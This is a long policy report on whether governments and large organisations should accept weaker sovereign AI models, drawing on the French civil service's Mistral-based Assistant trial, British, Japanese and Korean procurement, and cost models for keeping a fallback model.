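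About 10,000 French civil servants got licences for an AI tool called the Assistant from December 2025. On 16 June 2026, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that it would be extended to public staff generally. The first wave covers one million of the state's 2.6 million employees, according to Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026). Lecornu said that France should not depend on partners who can turn off access to AI. Xinhua's *La France va doter ses agents publics d'un outil d'IA "souverain" (PM)* (2026) gives protecting state data as the second reason. *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026) reported the same day that the government had also barred its staff from using tools such as ChatGPT.

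The announcement came four days after the US order that took Fable 5 offline. The trial had already been running for six months, so the order can't be why France chose Mistral, but it made the choice much easier to defend.

Official ambitions have consistently exceeded actual use. Mistral AI's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026) gives a final goal of 5.7 million public servants, but the published evidence comes from the 10,000 licences.

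### What staff thought of the Assistant

The government's public transformation directorate, DITP, evaluated the trial through questionnaires, interviews and a small experiment. DITP's *Expérimentation de l’Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026) reports these answers from testers in the finance and justice ministries:

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| The Assistant is useful for my job | 75% |
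| I would recommend it to a colleague | 65% |
| Other generative AI tools meet my needs better | 57% |
| I use non-sovereign tools less often at work because of it | 56% |

One tester said that ChatGPT was clearly ahead and that the Assistant's answers were sometimes short and thin. A manager judged the Assistant already very good for 90 per cent of uses. Both can be right, because most of the work was easy. In about 71 per cent of requests, staff asked the Assistant to produce something, such as a draft, summary, correction or translation. A weaker model often does such tasks well enough, and staff notice the gap mainly on the rest.

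The sample probably makes the tool look better than it is. Senior grades made up 86 per cent of respondents, only a fifth of testers were beginners with AI, and the number of replies from the finance ministries fell from 1,359 in December to 465 in June. People who had stopped using the Assistant had little reason to fill in the last questionnaire. Half the respondents said they used it at least weekly, whereas Cunéo and colleagues worked with an observed utilisation rate of 10 per cent. The two figures may define use differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the survey overstates how much an ordinary civil servant would use the tool.

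The firmer numbers come from the experiment, in which 33 volunteers summarised a six-page document and replied to a chain of emails, doing one task with the Assistant and the other without it. Two independent markers scored their work out of 20.

| Task | Time without | Time with | Mark without | Mark with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email reply | 21 min | 19 min | 14.14 | 15.09 |
| Summary | 33 min | 28 min | 14.15 | 15.43 |

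The Assistant saved roughly 12 per cent of the time spent on emails and 16 per cent on summaries, and quality rose slightly. DITP warns against generalising from about 30 people. A more important limit for this report is that the experiment compared the Assistant only with no AI. It shows that a sovereign model is better than nothing, but not how much France gave up by not renting a frontier model. A third group using a foreign model on the same harmless documents would have given a first estimate at little extra cost.

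In *L’État a choisi une IA répondant mal aux besoins des agents*, an opinion piece on the French site Contrepoints, Carbon (2026) argues that the state picked an AI that serves its staff badly. The 57 per cent who prefer other tools give that criticism some support, but a tool can be worse than ChatGPT without being bad, and three-quarters of the testers found this one useful. The preference may also be out of date, because the trial ended four months before Mistral released the much stronger Large 4.

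### A cheap assistant and a growing bill

Cunéo and colleagues put the pilot contract at around €300,000 a year, which pays for eight graphics processors and capacity for 10,000 active users. Because only about a tenth of staff with access were active, they estimate that the contract could cover nearly 100,000 people. That comes to €30 a year for each active user, or €3 for each person with access. They estimate that covering one to two million staff would cost about €3 million a year. Modern Ghana puts the cost of installation at about €700,000.

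A whole civil service can keep eight chips busy, so it avoids the high cost per answer that a single benefits office would face. Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which runs on OpenAI's models, had a list price of $30 a month per user when British departments tested it, about ten times the French cost per active user. Copilot does more, since it works inside documents and email. But for a plain chat assistant shared by many departments, France appears to have accepted worse answers in exchange for sovereignty while spending hardly any extra money.

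The inspectors say that SecNumCloud-qualified solutions often cost 20 to 40 per cent more than ordinary ones. If the €3 million includes a 40 per cent surcharge, the surcharge is about €0.9 million a year, which is small for a national administration.

The estimate depends heavily on low use, though. If half of a million staff became active, as the survey answers might suggest, the same rate would give €15 million. The estimate also excludes staff time, training and security checks, and the inspectors found that final costs usually exceed forecasts. La Lettre's *David Amiel cherche à freiner les dépenses des agents de l'État* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the government was considering limits on staff use of AI because payment per token was inflating its bills. Under a contract for a fixed number of chips, demand above capacity makes users wait longer, as in the Lisbon tests, but doesn't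 raise the bill.

### Soldiers and nuclear researchers

The French armed forces have gone further than the civil service. In February 2025, the ministère des Armées (2025) announced GenIAl.intradef, a generative AI platform on its internal network, open to all its civilian and military staff. In December, the ministry signed a three-year framework agreement with Mistral, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. The stated aim was to provide secure, sovereign tools for staff work and faster decisions.

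Ten months later the uses had become more specific. *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026), which draws on an interview with the ministry's AI agency, lists drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and working with Pendragon, a robotics unit. The government also promised the justice and interior ministries access to GenIAl in 2026, to process sensitive data and speed up visa decisions. Other ministries' interest in the platform is a mild sign that it works. Outsiders have no figures on accuracy or time saved, and are unlikely to get any for military planning.

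The CEA, France's atomic energy commission, has used Mistral's models for longer than almost any other public body. In June 2026, it announced that it was renewing its agreement with Mistral after more than two years (CEA, 2026). The CEA's platform, Maïa, which it still calls experimental, is meant for 22,000 staff. A renewal is better evidence than a first contract because the buyer has already used the product. It is still weak evidence about the performance penalty, since a nuclear research body had few alternatives to compare it with.

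The same applies to the armed forces. They cannot use a frontier model over the internet for secret documents, so a sovereign model should be compared with a closed American model on a disconnected system, or with an officer working without a model. Even a model a year behind the frontier can be clearly better than having none.

### Three banks

BNP Paribas announced in July 2024 that it had signed a multi-year agreement for all of Mistral's commercial models, which it had been testing since 2023. It valued the option of running them on its own premises. HSBC followed in December 2025 with a multi-year agreement to host Mistral's models itself, including future versions. Banks of this size have the engineers and steady demand that make self-hosting economical. Both announcements described what the banks would have access to and how they hoped to use it, from customer support to analysis of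 long documents, but neither reported measured results.

The Spanish bank BBVA instead chose ChatGPT Enterprise, starting with about 3,000 licences in 2024. In December 2025 it agreed to extend the service to all of its roughly 120,000 employees. The bank said that users saved nearly three hours a week on routine tasks, but this is the employees' own estimate, published with a supplier that has an interest in the result. Still, BBVA expanded in stages and had some evidence of use before its largest purchase.

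All three banks are subject to DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience, for their business in the EU, so DORA allows either choice. How much a bank gains from a model may also depend on how it organises the work. Cunéo and colleagues describe a large French bank that limited itself to eight uses of AI and reorganised the work around each one. For example, it merged the departments that handled claims before it put AI agents on them. A bank that does this with a slightly weaker model may well gain more than one that gives everybody the strongest chatbot and changes nothing else.

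### Britain rents

The British government considered sovereignty but still chose American models for most of its work. Its AI action plan of January 2025 called for a unit to build sovereign capability. Within months, the government signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2025, the Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT Enterprise for 2,500 staff, as OpenAI began offering to store customers' data in Britain. Local storage satisfies a rule on location, but American authorities can still order the company to hand over the data under the CLOUD Act, and local storage would not have kept the service running in June 2026.

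Britain's choice of tasks limits the harm that relying on American models could do. Its suite of administrative tools, called Humphrey, includes Extract, which uses Google's Gemini to turn old planning documents into data, and Consult, which uses OpenAI's models to sort replies to public consultations. Much of this material is public or soon will be, and a department could delay either job by three weeks. Using two developers also makes Britain somewhat less dependent on either one, but because both are American, it gives little protection against political decisions in the United States.

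Britain has published more about its results than most governments. In a trial of Microsoft's Copilot with 20,000 civil servants in late 2024, users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade examined its own share of the trial more closely and found that Copilot helped with summaries and written drafts but made some spreadsheet work slower and worse. It found no evidence that the time saved had raised productivity.

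The self-reported time savings are too unreliable to show which country chose better. In the French results, about half of the people who saved time put the saving at under an hour a week, well below those 26 minutes a day. In the French experiment, an official would have had to write about five summaries a day to save 26 minutes. The performance penalty might explain the difference, but so might the questions, optimistic estimates, or Copilot's integration into programs people already use.

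Britain's approach is common. Cunéo and colleagues surveyed 13 countries and found that most want control over infrastructure and data but consider self-sufficiency out of reach, so they also buy commercial products. Lu and colleagues mention a 12-month agreement between the Australian government and OpenAI, and note that such purchases often go undisclosed. A ministry that chooses a sovereign model, by contrast, usually wants people to know, so any list of public cases overstates the share of buyers that chose sovereign models.

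### Buyers that run both

One of the French companies in the inspectors' report, a large unnamed public-service organisation, has three levels of tool. Staff use a licensed consumer chatbot for ordinary material, a generative AI portal on local servers for more sensitive data, and a specialised tool on the secure intranet for the most sensitive. The company can use a strong commercial model for most work without sending all its data abroad.

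The weakness is that employees have to sort their own work correctly many times a day, and the most capable tool is likely to be the one with the loosest rules. Cunéo and colleagues point out that AI can also combine harmless facts into sensitive ones, for instance by matching several public records to identify a person. A clerk who classifies each document correctly may still put together a sensitive file in the wrong tool.

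Japan's Digital Agency offers foreign and domestic models through a single portal, Gennai, which it opened to its own staff in May 2025. In the first three months, about 950 of some 1,200 employees used it more than 65,000 times. The agency announced a partnership with OpenAI that October. In December it added a translation model from the Japanese developer Preferred Networks and invited other domestic developers to submit models for trial.

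If a supplier disappears, an agency with a shared portal can change the model behind it while staff keep using the same screen. The agency can also send the same request to a foreign and a domestic model and compare the answers, which the French trial didn't do. Germany's federal platform, Kipitz, connects its applications to departments' own knowledge bases and IT systems, which is useful in the same way as long as those connections don't depend on one model.

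### South Korea's 95 per cent

South Korea is unusual because it stated in advance how large a performance gap it would accept. In August 2025, its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, to develop national foundation models. The models were to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's latest leading models. The target rises as those leading models improve, and the ministry planned to drop teams after regular evaluations.

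The ministry eliminated two of the five teams at the first evaluation, in January 2026. NC AI scored too low. Naver Cloud, which many had regarded as a favourite, performed well enough but failed the test of independence because its model used a component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. A hospital that only wants a model nobody can switch off would have had no reason to reject Naver's.

How strict a 5 per cent limit is depends on the test. In the earlier example of two models eight points apart on the capability scale, the weaker one reaches 97 per cent of the stronger one's score on the easy test and 72 per cent on the harder one, so it would pass on the first and fail on the second. A buyer who copies the Korean target should specify the tests as well as the percentage, and replace them when the leading models get nearly everything right.

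Even so, this project has a published target, which the other cases lack. The target lets parliament, the press and future users see whether the project met its goal, and it commits the ministry to measuring the gap.

| Buyer | Date | Choice | Main reason | What is known about the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French civil service | Trial from December 2025, wider roll-out from June 2026 | Mistral's closed models on a French cloud | Fear of a cut-off, protection of state data | 75% find it useful, 57% say other tools serve them better |
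| French armed forces | Agreement in December 2025 | Mistral | Secure, sovereign tools | A growing list of uses |
| CEA | Since about 2024 | Mistral | Protection of sensitive data | Renewed in June 2026 |
| HSBC | December 2025 | Mistral, self-hosted | Control over hosting | Announcement only |
| BBVA | 2024 to 2025 | ChatGPT Enterprise | Productivity | Nearly three hours saved a week, self-reported |
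| British government | 2024 to 2025 | Models from OpenAI, Google and others | Productivity | 26 minutes saved a day, self-reported; one department found no rise in productivity |
| Japan's Digital Agency | From May 2025 | Foreign and domestic models in one portal | Choice of model for each task | About 950 of 1,200 staff used it in three months |
| South Korea | August 2025 | New national models | Independence at 95% of leading performance | Two of five teams dropped in January 2026 |

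### Staff who use foreign tools anyway

A ministry can choose a sovereign model, but its employees can still use other chatbots on their phones. DITP's *Perception des agents publics sur l’arrivée de l’IA au travail* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,867 French public employees who already had some contact with AI tools. Of these, 85 per cent used tools provided by their employer, and 55 per cent said they used chatbots informally at work, on their own initiative. At least 40 per cent must therefore have used both, so providing an official tool doesn't by itself stop people from using another.

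These people already knew AI, so the figure is too high for the whole public service. Cunéo and colleagues cite a separate study in which 40 per cent of local authority staff used AI tools without permission, and a research institute's finding that ChatGPT had become the most common of these tools.

The quality of the approved tools is a large part of the explanation. When asked what held back AI in their organisation, 47 per cent of respondents named the performance of the tools they had been given, making it the most common answer. A weak model can therefore put data at risk as well as give worse answers. When an official finds the approved model too weak and pastes a case into a private account, the data goes abroad without a contract, an audit trail or a promise to delete it. The office would have had all three if it had rented the same foreign model properly.

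The Assistant reduced this leakage, since 56 per cent of testers said they used foreign tools less often. They had not necessarily stopped, though, and the true effect may be smaller because they were reporting the habit to an employer that was about to forbid it. The ban that followed in June could reduce the use of foreign tools further or just make staff less willing to admit it, and it would be hard to tell which from a later survey.

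Rules on data can also defeat the purpose of a sovereign model. In the April survey, 30 per cent named the ban on processing personal or sensitive data as an obstacle to using AI. Some testers of the Assistant made the same complaint, although it runs on machines with France's strictest cloud qualification. A ministry that buys a sovereign model but bans sensitive data from it accepts weaker answers and gets little of the confidentiality it paid for. There may be good reasons for such a ban during a trial, but an administration that keeps it afterwards should ask whether it needs a sovereign model for that work.

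### Similar tasks, and few comparisons

Officials in different countries use these assistants for much the same tasks. They draft, summarise, translate and search, whether with the Assistant in France, Kipitz in Germany or Pair, a secure tool for civil servants in Singapore. Controllable models lose least on these tasks, and a general chatbot's gains on them are modest. Cunéo and colleagues report a much larger effect from a narrow tool. After staff who answer complaints and comments on the French site Services publics + got an AI system for searching documents, the average response time fell from 19 days to three. Other changes may have contributed, but this 84 per cent reduction is far larger than any gain in the Assistant's trial. As in the Portuguese case, finding the right page may matter more than using the best model.

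The armed forces are the main exception, since mission planning is harder and mistakes have worse consequences. They also had the least freedom to choose.

None of the buyers above is known to have published a comparison of sovereign and frontier models on its own work before signing a contract. South Korea measured the gap, but it did so in a competition among developers, using tests of general ability. The French evaluation took place during the trial and did not include a rival model. In Portugal, university researchers compared the two kinds of model only after the government had bought its chatbot.

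This is understandable because confidential work is hard to test on a foreign service, suppliers don't want losing results published, and a minister who has announced a sovereign tool has nothing to gain from a comparison that ranks it second. French officials also lack a suitable method. The state's standard tool for judging digital projects, MAREVA 2, dates from 2007 and counts gains only in staff and time, according to Cunéo and colleagues, so it wouldn't capture a drop in answer quality.

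The evidence doesn't show whether France and Korea lost much by choosing sovereign models, or whether British civil servants, who use frontier models, get more done than French ones. Many projects also never get far enough for anyone to tell. The inspectors estimate that 70 to 95 per cent of early AI pilots in companies and foreign administrations fail, partly because organisations start so many of them cheaply. They also blame organisation, budgets and late attention to legal rules, all of which can make a project fail whichever model it uses.

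## Should public buyers accept weaker models to keep a domestic developer alive?

A country may well need a domestic developer that can build AI models, but having ministries use a weaker model every day is an inefficient way to support one. The developer receives only the contract price, while the public pays that price and also gets worse answers. Governments can usually support a developer more cheaply with grants, shared computing power or standby contracts.

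### One hospital's share of a national benefit

Suppose a country has 1,000 large public buyers, such as hospitals, and a domestic developer's survival is worth €400 million a year to it. Each buyer loses €200,000 a year by using the developer's model. If all of them buy it and the developer survives as a result, the country loses €200 million a year, half of what the developer's survival is worth.

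A single hospital's order, by contrast, might raise the developer's chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point. That increase is worth €400,000 to the country, but the hospital and its patients receive only about a thousandth of that benefit, or €400, at a cost of €200,000.

These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever a whole country shares a benefit and one institution bears the loss. A hospital board that refuses to buy is doing its job. A government that wants the national benefit can order hospitals to buy the model, but unless it compensates them, it makes patients bear the burden of its industrial policy without recording that burden in any budget.

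### The case for paying

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, made the best-known case for a European frontier developer in his LinkedIn essay "Build or surrender" on 15 October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* that Mensch called leaving frontier models to the United States and China "a fundamental mistake". He argued that Europe did much the same with the internet and now pays American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral-Chef*, he also argued that the internet runs on open protocols that nobody owns, whereas the owner of a model can change its price, restrict its uses or withdraw a version.

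Jarek Kutylowski, chief executive of the German translation company DeepL, supports Mensch. Kutylowski says companies now spend part of their software budgets on AI models instead of engineers' salaries, and that without European models this money goes to the United States.

Both men run companies that would gain from such a policy. Mistral, valued at €21 billion in September, wants to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year and needs more capital to do so. Mensch also belongs to a group of executives that lobbies the president of the European Commission directly, according to The Next Web's *Europe's biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group*. The €260 billion covers cloud services and software of all kinds, so it is a poor guide to what dependence on foreign models will cost.

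To justify buying a weaker model, a government also has to believe that domestic demand keeps the developer alive, that a country without a developer must accept whatever terms foreign developers offer, and that lost skills are slow to rebuild.

Public offices probably can't finance a frontier developer by using its chatbot. Mistral AI asks Europe to "drive demand for homegrown AI" in its policy proposals, but French inspectors' estimate for the civil service's Assistant was only €30 a year per active user. If thirty million public employees across the EU had access at that price and a tenth of them were active, as in France, the developer would earn €90 million a year. If half were active, it would earn €450 million, still well below the cost of one large frontier training run. Military work, agents that process far more text, and private customers could bring in much more.

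Private customers at home may also leave. 虎嗅网's *造，还是投降？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the dispute, reports that the German search engine Ecosia halved its costs by replacing Mistral's models with Chinese open-weight models run on European servers. A government that made up the lost revenue would be supporting a supplier that a European customer had found too expensive.

There is better evidence that access comes with conditions. Song and colleagues, in a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, cite the United Arab Emirates, which obtained secure access to American computing power by accepting export controls and limits on work with China. In September, Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, warned that within a few years AI would help dispatch trains, clear payments and choose which tax returns to audit. According to 虎嗅网, she was concerned that losing access would then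 give the other side unprecedented bargaining power over tariffs and digital taxes.

A country with a usable model of its own could refuse such demands even if the model was only second best. The same commentary compares this to generic medicines, which can lower the price of the original drug before they sell in large numbers.

But buyers willing to run Chinese weights already have an alternative, and in October the best downloadable Chinese model scored higher than Mistral's. Mensch replies that people who rely on others' openness do not decide what is released next, when, or under which licence. Beijing's draft export controls lend his argument some support. A domestic developer is therefore most valuable as protection against losing American and Chinese models together, or to buyers who are not allowed to use Chinese weights. It adds much less protection against losing American models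 alone.

Anyone could still run Large 4 if Mistral closed, but Europe might lose the people able to build its successor. Much of what they know, such as how to rescue a failing training run spread across tens of thousands of chips, never appears in papers. Vincent Sitzmann, a researcher at MIT, answered Mensch's essay by pointing out that young researchers learn the fundamentals at frontier laboratories and later leave to found companies.

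Mistral's history supports Sitzmann's claim that such laboratories are valuable, but not the claim that Europeans need to own them. One of its three founders came from Google DeepMind's Paris office and two from Meta's laboratory there, and they released their first model within months of starting the company in 2023. Relying on foreign-owned laboratories still carries some risk, because the owner can close a branch or keep its best methods at headquarters. But a country needs people with recent experience of training large models, and keeping one particular company alive is only one way to have them.

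### The case for building on bought models

In September 2026 Max Junestrand, who runs Legora, a Swedish company that makes AI tools for lawyers, called a European frontier laboratory wishful thinking and said Europe should build applications on the models it can buy. Stanciuc notes in *Legora's CEO says a European frontier lab is wishful thinking* (2026) that Legora runs entirely on models from American laboratories, and that money Europe doesn't spend on a laboratory is available to companies like Legora.

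Legora is good evidence that a European company can do well without a model of its own. Stanciuc reported in *Swedish legal AI firm Legora raises $550M led by Atreides* (2026) that its annual recurring revenue passed $200 million in October and that investors valued it at $8.8 billion. But Junestrand admitted that getting the newest models later than American customers was "absolutely" a competitive disadvantage.

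Legora's Max Junestrand said in Turin in October that sovereignty matters for energy, defence and infrastructure, but makes no sense in software for companies with offices in Europe, America and Asia (Constantin, 2026, *Legora’s Max Junestrand says sovereignty belongs in energy, not apps*). His argument applies less well to public bodies than to Legora's customers. A tax office or a hospital operates in one country, and people would struggle without it much as they would without electricity.

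The Tony Blair Institute argues that countries fall behind when they fail to use AI, whether or not they build it. In 2025, only 20 per cent of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI, ranging from 42 per cent in Denmark to 5.2 per cent in Romania. A public body adds to the problem if it gives its staff a tool they avoid. Song and colleagues want a domestic fallback for critical services, but think governments often overstate how much computing capacity this requires. The institute also has an interest in the debate, since its largest donor in recent years has been the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of the American cloud company Oracle.

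Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, now leans the same way. On 16 September she told the European Parliament that Europe could draw the greatest value from frontier technology without developing it, according to *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026). In the previous year's speech, she had called European AI "essential to Europe's future independence". She has no model to sell, but she has an interest in promoting the Commission's planned industrial AI initiatives in health, transport, food, manufacturing, defence and space (European Commission, *State of the Union 2026*, 2026).

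An essay on the website of the Brussels university VUB, written just after the June cut-off, argues that Europe cannot build a model that competes with the best, because their improvement is self-reinforcing. This is a serious objection to trying to match the best models, but a weaker one to staying some months behind them, which would be enough for a fallback. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, takes roughly this middle position. In Lemke's view, Europe doesn't need to win the race for scale, but it can't keep an advantage in applications without enough technical depth in models and hardware.

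Buying foreign models can also involve concessions beyond the purchase price. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects to proposals that Europe should give almost anything for access to American frontier models, including energy and permitting incentives for the largest cloud companies. A fair comparison has to count those concessions as well as the subsidy to a domestic developer.

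### An estimate for Asia and the Pacific

In June 2026, the consulting firm Oxford Economics estimated the cost of strict sovereignty rules in Asia and the Pacific. The AI Adoption Initiative commissioned the study. Computer Weekly's *Strict sovereign AI policies could cost APAC economies billions* describes the initiative as a global community of AI policy experts, which does not identify who funded the study. The funding is worth checking because large cloud companies would benefit if governments followed the study's advice.

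Oxford Economics sorted policies into five levels. At the loosest, a government keeps access to global cloud companies and requires local storage only for a few highly sensitive tasks. At the strictest, it demands domestic ownership of everything from data centres to models. The economists estimated the direct costs of infrastructure, chips and staff training, and the output lost because organisations adopt AI later.

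At the strictest level, Japan would pay an extra $149.7 billion between 2025 and 2035, and India $102.5 billion. Companies would adopt AI three to five years later, which would cost Japan more than $58.2 billion in lost productivity by 2035. Smaller, scattered data centres would also use more energy and water than the largest cloud companies' data centres do for the same work.

Japan's direct cost is about $14 billion a year, roughly a third of one per cent of its GDP. Japan spends several times that on defence, so a government that feared a long cut-off might consider the cost affordable.

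Henry Worthington, a managing director at Oxford Economics, says delayed adoption probably causes most of the GDP loss under strict policies. The direct cost given for Japan is more than twice the loss from delay, but part of the money spent building a data centre in Japan counts as Japanese output. Both can therefore be right, and adding the two figures would overstate the lost GDP.

The length of the delay is the most doubtful part of the study. Worthington considers delays almost inevitable, and points to South Korea, whose security rules long kept foreign cloud companies out of most public work. But a country where organisations can download a good open-weight model might lose far less than three years. The study also leaves out China, the clearest case of a restrictive market with successful developers, on the ground that its size makes it hard to copy. That reasoning suits a small country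 like Singapore better than one as large as India.

The reported costs also leave out the benefit of avoiding a cut-off, and they are for a much stricter policy than the one discussed here. If a government prefers a domestic model for its own letters, companies can still rent whichever models they like. Worthington also recommends different safeguards for different uses.

### When every country protects itself

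Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger consider what happens when many countries protect themselves at once. Farrell and Newman had explained how a state can use its control of a hub. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), the three economists model how the hub's customers respond:

1. A dominant country supplies a service that becomes better or cheaper as more countries use it, so the alternatives remain poor.
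2. That country can threaten to withdraw the service. Its customers will accept costly demands as long as those demands cost less than switching to the next best option.
3. Other governments foresee this and reduce their dependence in advance, for example by taxing the foreign service or subsidising one at home. They give up some efficiency so that later threats have less force.
4. The shared service now has fewer users and becomes less valuable to everyone who still relies on it, which gives other governments more reason to leave as well.

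Suppose five customer countries can each gain €5 billion by protecting themselves, but each country's protection costs each of the others €2 billion. Each country is better off protecting itself, whatever the others do. But if all five do so, each gains €5 billion and loses €8 billion from the other four's protection, leaving it €3 billion worse off than if none had acted.

Frontier AI fits the model in one important way. A training run costs the same however many customers a developer has, so a developer that loses its European customers has to charge others more or train less. In the model, the damage comes from shrinking this shared service. A government that funds an open-weight AI model, however, adds a service that other countries can also download, which makes them harder to coerce. Bans and purchasing quotas therefore look worse in this model than support for an additional developer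 that others can use.

Clayton and colleagues also find that a dominant supplier's power grows disproportionately as it approaches control of the whole supply. A standard formula from trade economics shows the effect:

proportional rise in cost after a cut-off = (1 − supplier's share)^(−1 / (σ − 1)) − 1

Here σ, which must be greater than 1, measures how easily buyers can replace one supplier's product with another's. If σ is 5, losing a supplier with 95 per cent of the market raises the cost of getting the same result by 111 per cent. The increase is 50 per cent if the supplier has 80 per cent of the market, and 19 per cent if it has half. Moving enough spending to other suppliers to reduce the largest one's share from 95 to 80 per cent therefore cuts the potential cost increase by more than half.

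The right value of σ for AI models is uncertain, and the formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can expand to meet demand, which would require spare chips. Even so, a country can weaken a foreign threat considerably without moving most of its public services to a domestic model.

### What Galileo does and doesn't support

Europe has paid to duplicate an ally's service before. In the 1990s, the American GPS system was free to use, but the US military controlled it and, until 2000, deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. European governments decided to build their own system, Galileo, despite American objections. A plan for private companies to share the cost collapsed in 2007, leaving taxpayers to fund it. Galileo came late and over budget, and in July 2019 it failed for about a week. It now works, and 虎嗅网 argues that Galileo lets Europe refuse terms on satellite navigation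 that it would once have had to accept.

Europe's public funding of Galileo is a good precedent for paying for a backup, but a poor one for giving hospitals a weaker tool, because nobody had to give up GPS. An ordinary phone combines both signals to get a more accurate position. When Galileo failed in 2019, most people noticed nothing because their phones kept using GPS.

Galileo also had an easier target. A navigation signal from 2016 is still useful ten years later, but a model that matches the frontier today will be well behind in two years, and its developer has to pay to train each new generation. GPS had few alternatives, and building one took decades. A home-built AI model is less valuable because a ministry can download a competent one in an afternoon.

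Galileo did not end Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers either. In 2024, the American company SpaceX launched four Galileo satellites because Russian rockets were no longer available and Europe's new rocket was delayed. European AI models similarly run on American chips.

### Paying for a developer without a weaker tool

A government should check what the alternative would cost before it calls a domestic purchase a subsidy. The French Assistant, for example, costs €3 million a year for 100,000 active users. Suppose each user loses ten minutes a month compared with a better model. At €40 an hour, the lost time is worth €8 million a year, which brings the total cost to €11 million. If the better model cost the same to run, the state could rent it and give Mistral a €3 million grant for a total of €6 million.

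But the ten-minute figure is invented, and foreign assistants may not cost the same. At roughly the list price of Microsoft's Copilot, a foreign assistant would cost about €30 million. France might then be right to buy from Mistral on price alone, whether or not this helps keep a national developer alive.

Where the domestic model really is the worse buy, a government has several other ways to pay for the developer's survival:

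| Way of paying | Who bears the cost? | What does the developer get? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use the weaker model | The public body and the people it serves | Revenue and feedback | Worse services for small sums |
| Standby contract | The treasury | A steady fee | Little feedback if nobody uses the model |
| Grant or free computing time | Taxpayers | Money or chips | No customers to test the result |
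| Joint public laboratory | Taxpayers in several countries | Trained staff and shared research | Slow decisions and disputes over location |

The EU has already begun to spend on this scale. In July, the Commission launched a €30 billion plan for seven large AI computing centres, according to 观察者网's *冯德莱恩想放弃追赶中美，欧盟企业不干了* (2026), which relays a Politico report. That is more than €4 billion per centre, while a chat assistant for thirty million public employees might bring in €90 million a year. The Commission has also chosen a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model with at least 400 billion parameters, covering all 24 official EU languages. Public bodies could try that model alongside the ones they rent and adopt it only where it is good enough.

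The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes going further with a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Several governments would jointly run an institution with enough computing power to train frontier-scale models, and work with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India. Pooling would let the members share one training bill. It would also deal with the problem in the coercion model, because they would no longer be protecting themselves separately.

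Public projects of this kind can go badly, though. Most people think Gaia-X, Europe's earlier attempt to organise a sovereign cloud by committee, fell far short of its aims. A commenter on the blog Silicon Continent who co-wrote a proposal for a CERN for AI no longer favours a publicly funded effort to compete directly with frontier laboratories. The commenter also distrusts strategies that rely on open models, and wants Europe to build more computing capacity.

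Europe could aim for what an article in Lawfare calls "AI latency", by analogy with countries that could build a nuclear weapon quickly but have not. It would maintain the staff, institutions and computing power to produce a "good enough" model in a crisis, partly by training open-weight models further. This would cost less than matching every American release and would preserve the skills that Mensch and Sitzmann worry about. Good engineers would be hard to keep on a project that may never have users, so they would need to train and release real models regularly.

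A standby contract can help keep a domestic developer alive. The government pays the developer to maintain a fallback model, and staff send it enough routine work to reveal its faults while using the best available model for the rest. The government can tie renewal to measured performance, as South Korea does when it drops teams from its national project, so that it doesn't support a failing company indefinitely. The contract should also secure the government's access to the model's weights in case a foreign company buys the developer.

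Some purchasing preference for a domestic model is still reasonable. If staff can't tell its translations or summaries from those of the best foreign model, the public loses little by choosing it, and the developer gets paying users who will report the model's mistakes.

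## How can a buyer work out whether the penalty is worth paying?

A buyer can estimate the yearly cost of three arrangements: a frontier model alone, a sovereign model alone, and a frontier model with a tested fallback. On plausible figures, the frontier model with a fallback usually costs least, as long as the buyer may lawfully send its data to the frontier model's supplier. A sovereign model alone costs less when it does the job almost as well as the frontier model, because the buyer doesn't have to pay to keep a second model ready.

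### Pricing the three arrangements

An organisation that relies on a frontier model alone pays nothing extra until it loses access:

expected yearly loss = p × D × L

Here p is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, D is its length in days and L is the loss per day.

An organisation that uses only a sovereign model incurs the performance penalty, G, every year, whether or not a cut-off happens. G should include any difference in running costs.

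With a fallback, the organisation pays a standby cost, c, every year. If a cut-off comes, it loses L a day for the t days that the switch takes. After that it loses only g, the daily penalty of working with the weaker model:

expected yearly cost = c + p × (t × L + (D − t) × g)

This applies when the cut-off lasts longer than the switch takes. If access returns before the switch is complete, the organisation has lost D × L and has also paid for the standby.

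Suppose, using invented figures, that an agency's AI service is worth €20m a year more than doing the work by hand. A sovereign model would be worth 10 per cent less, so G is €2m a year and g is about €5,500 a day. The agency puts the chance of a cut-off at 10 per cent a year. A day without any model costs €0.2m, nearly four times what the service is worth on an ordinary day, because the clerks who used to do the work have moved to other jobs and cases pile up. A fallback costs €0.3m a year, roughly the rent of one large server, and takes two days to bring into use.

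| Arrangement | Expected yearly cost if a cut-off lasts 19 days | Expected yearly cost if it lasts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model alone | €0.38m | €7.3m |
| Sovereign model alone | €2m | €2m |
| Frontier model with tested fallback | €0.35m | €0.54m |

If cut-offs last 19 days, as in June 2026, the agency does about equally well with or without a fallback, and a sovereign model alone costs more than five times as much as either option. If they last a year, going without a fallback becomes the worst choice.

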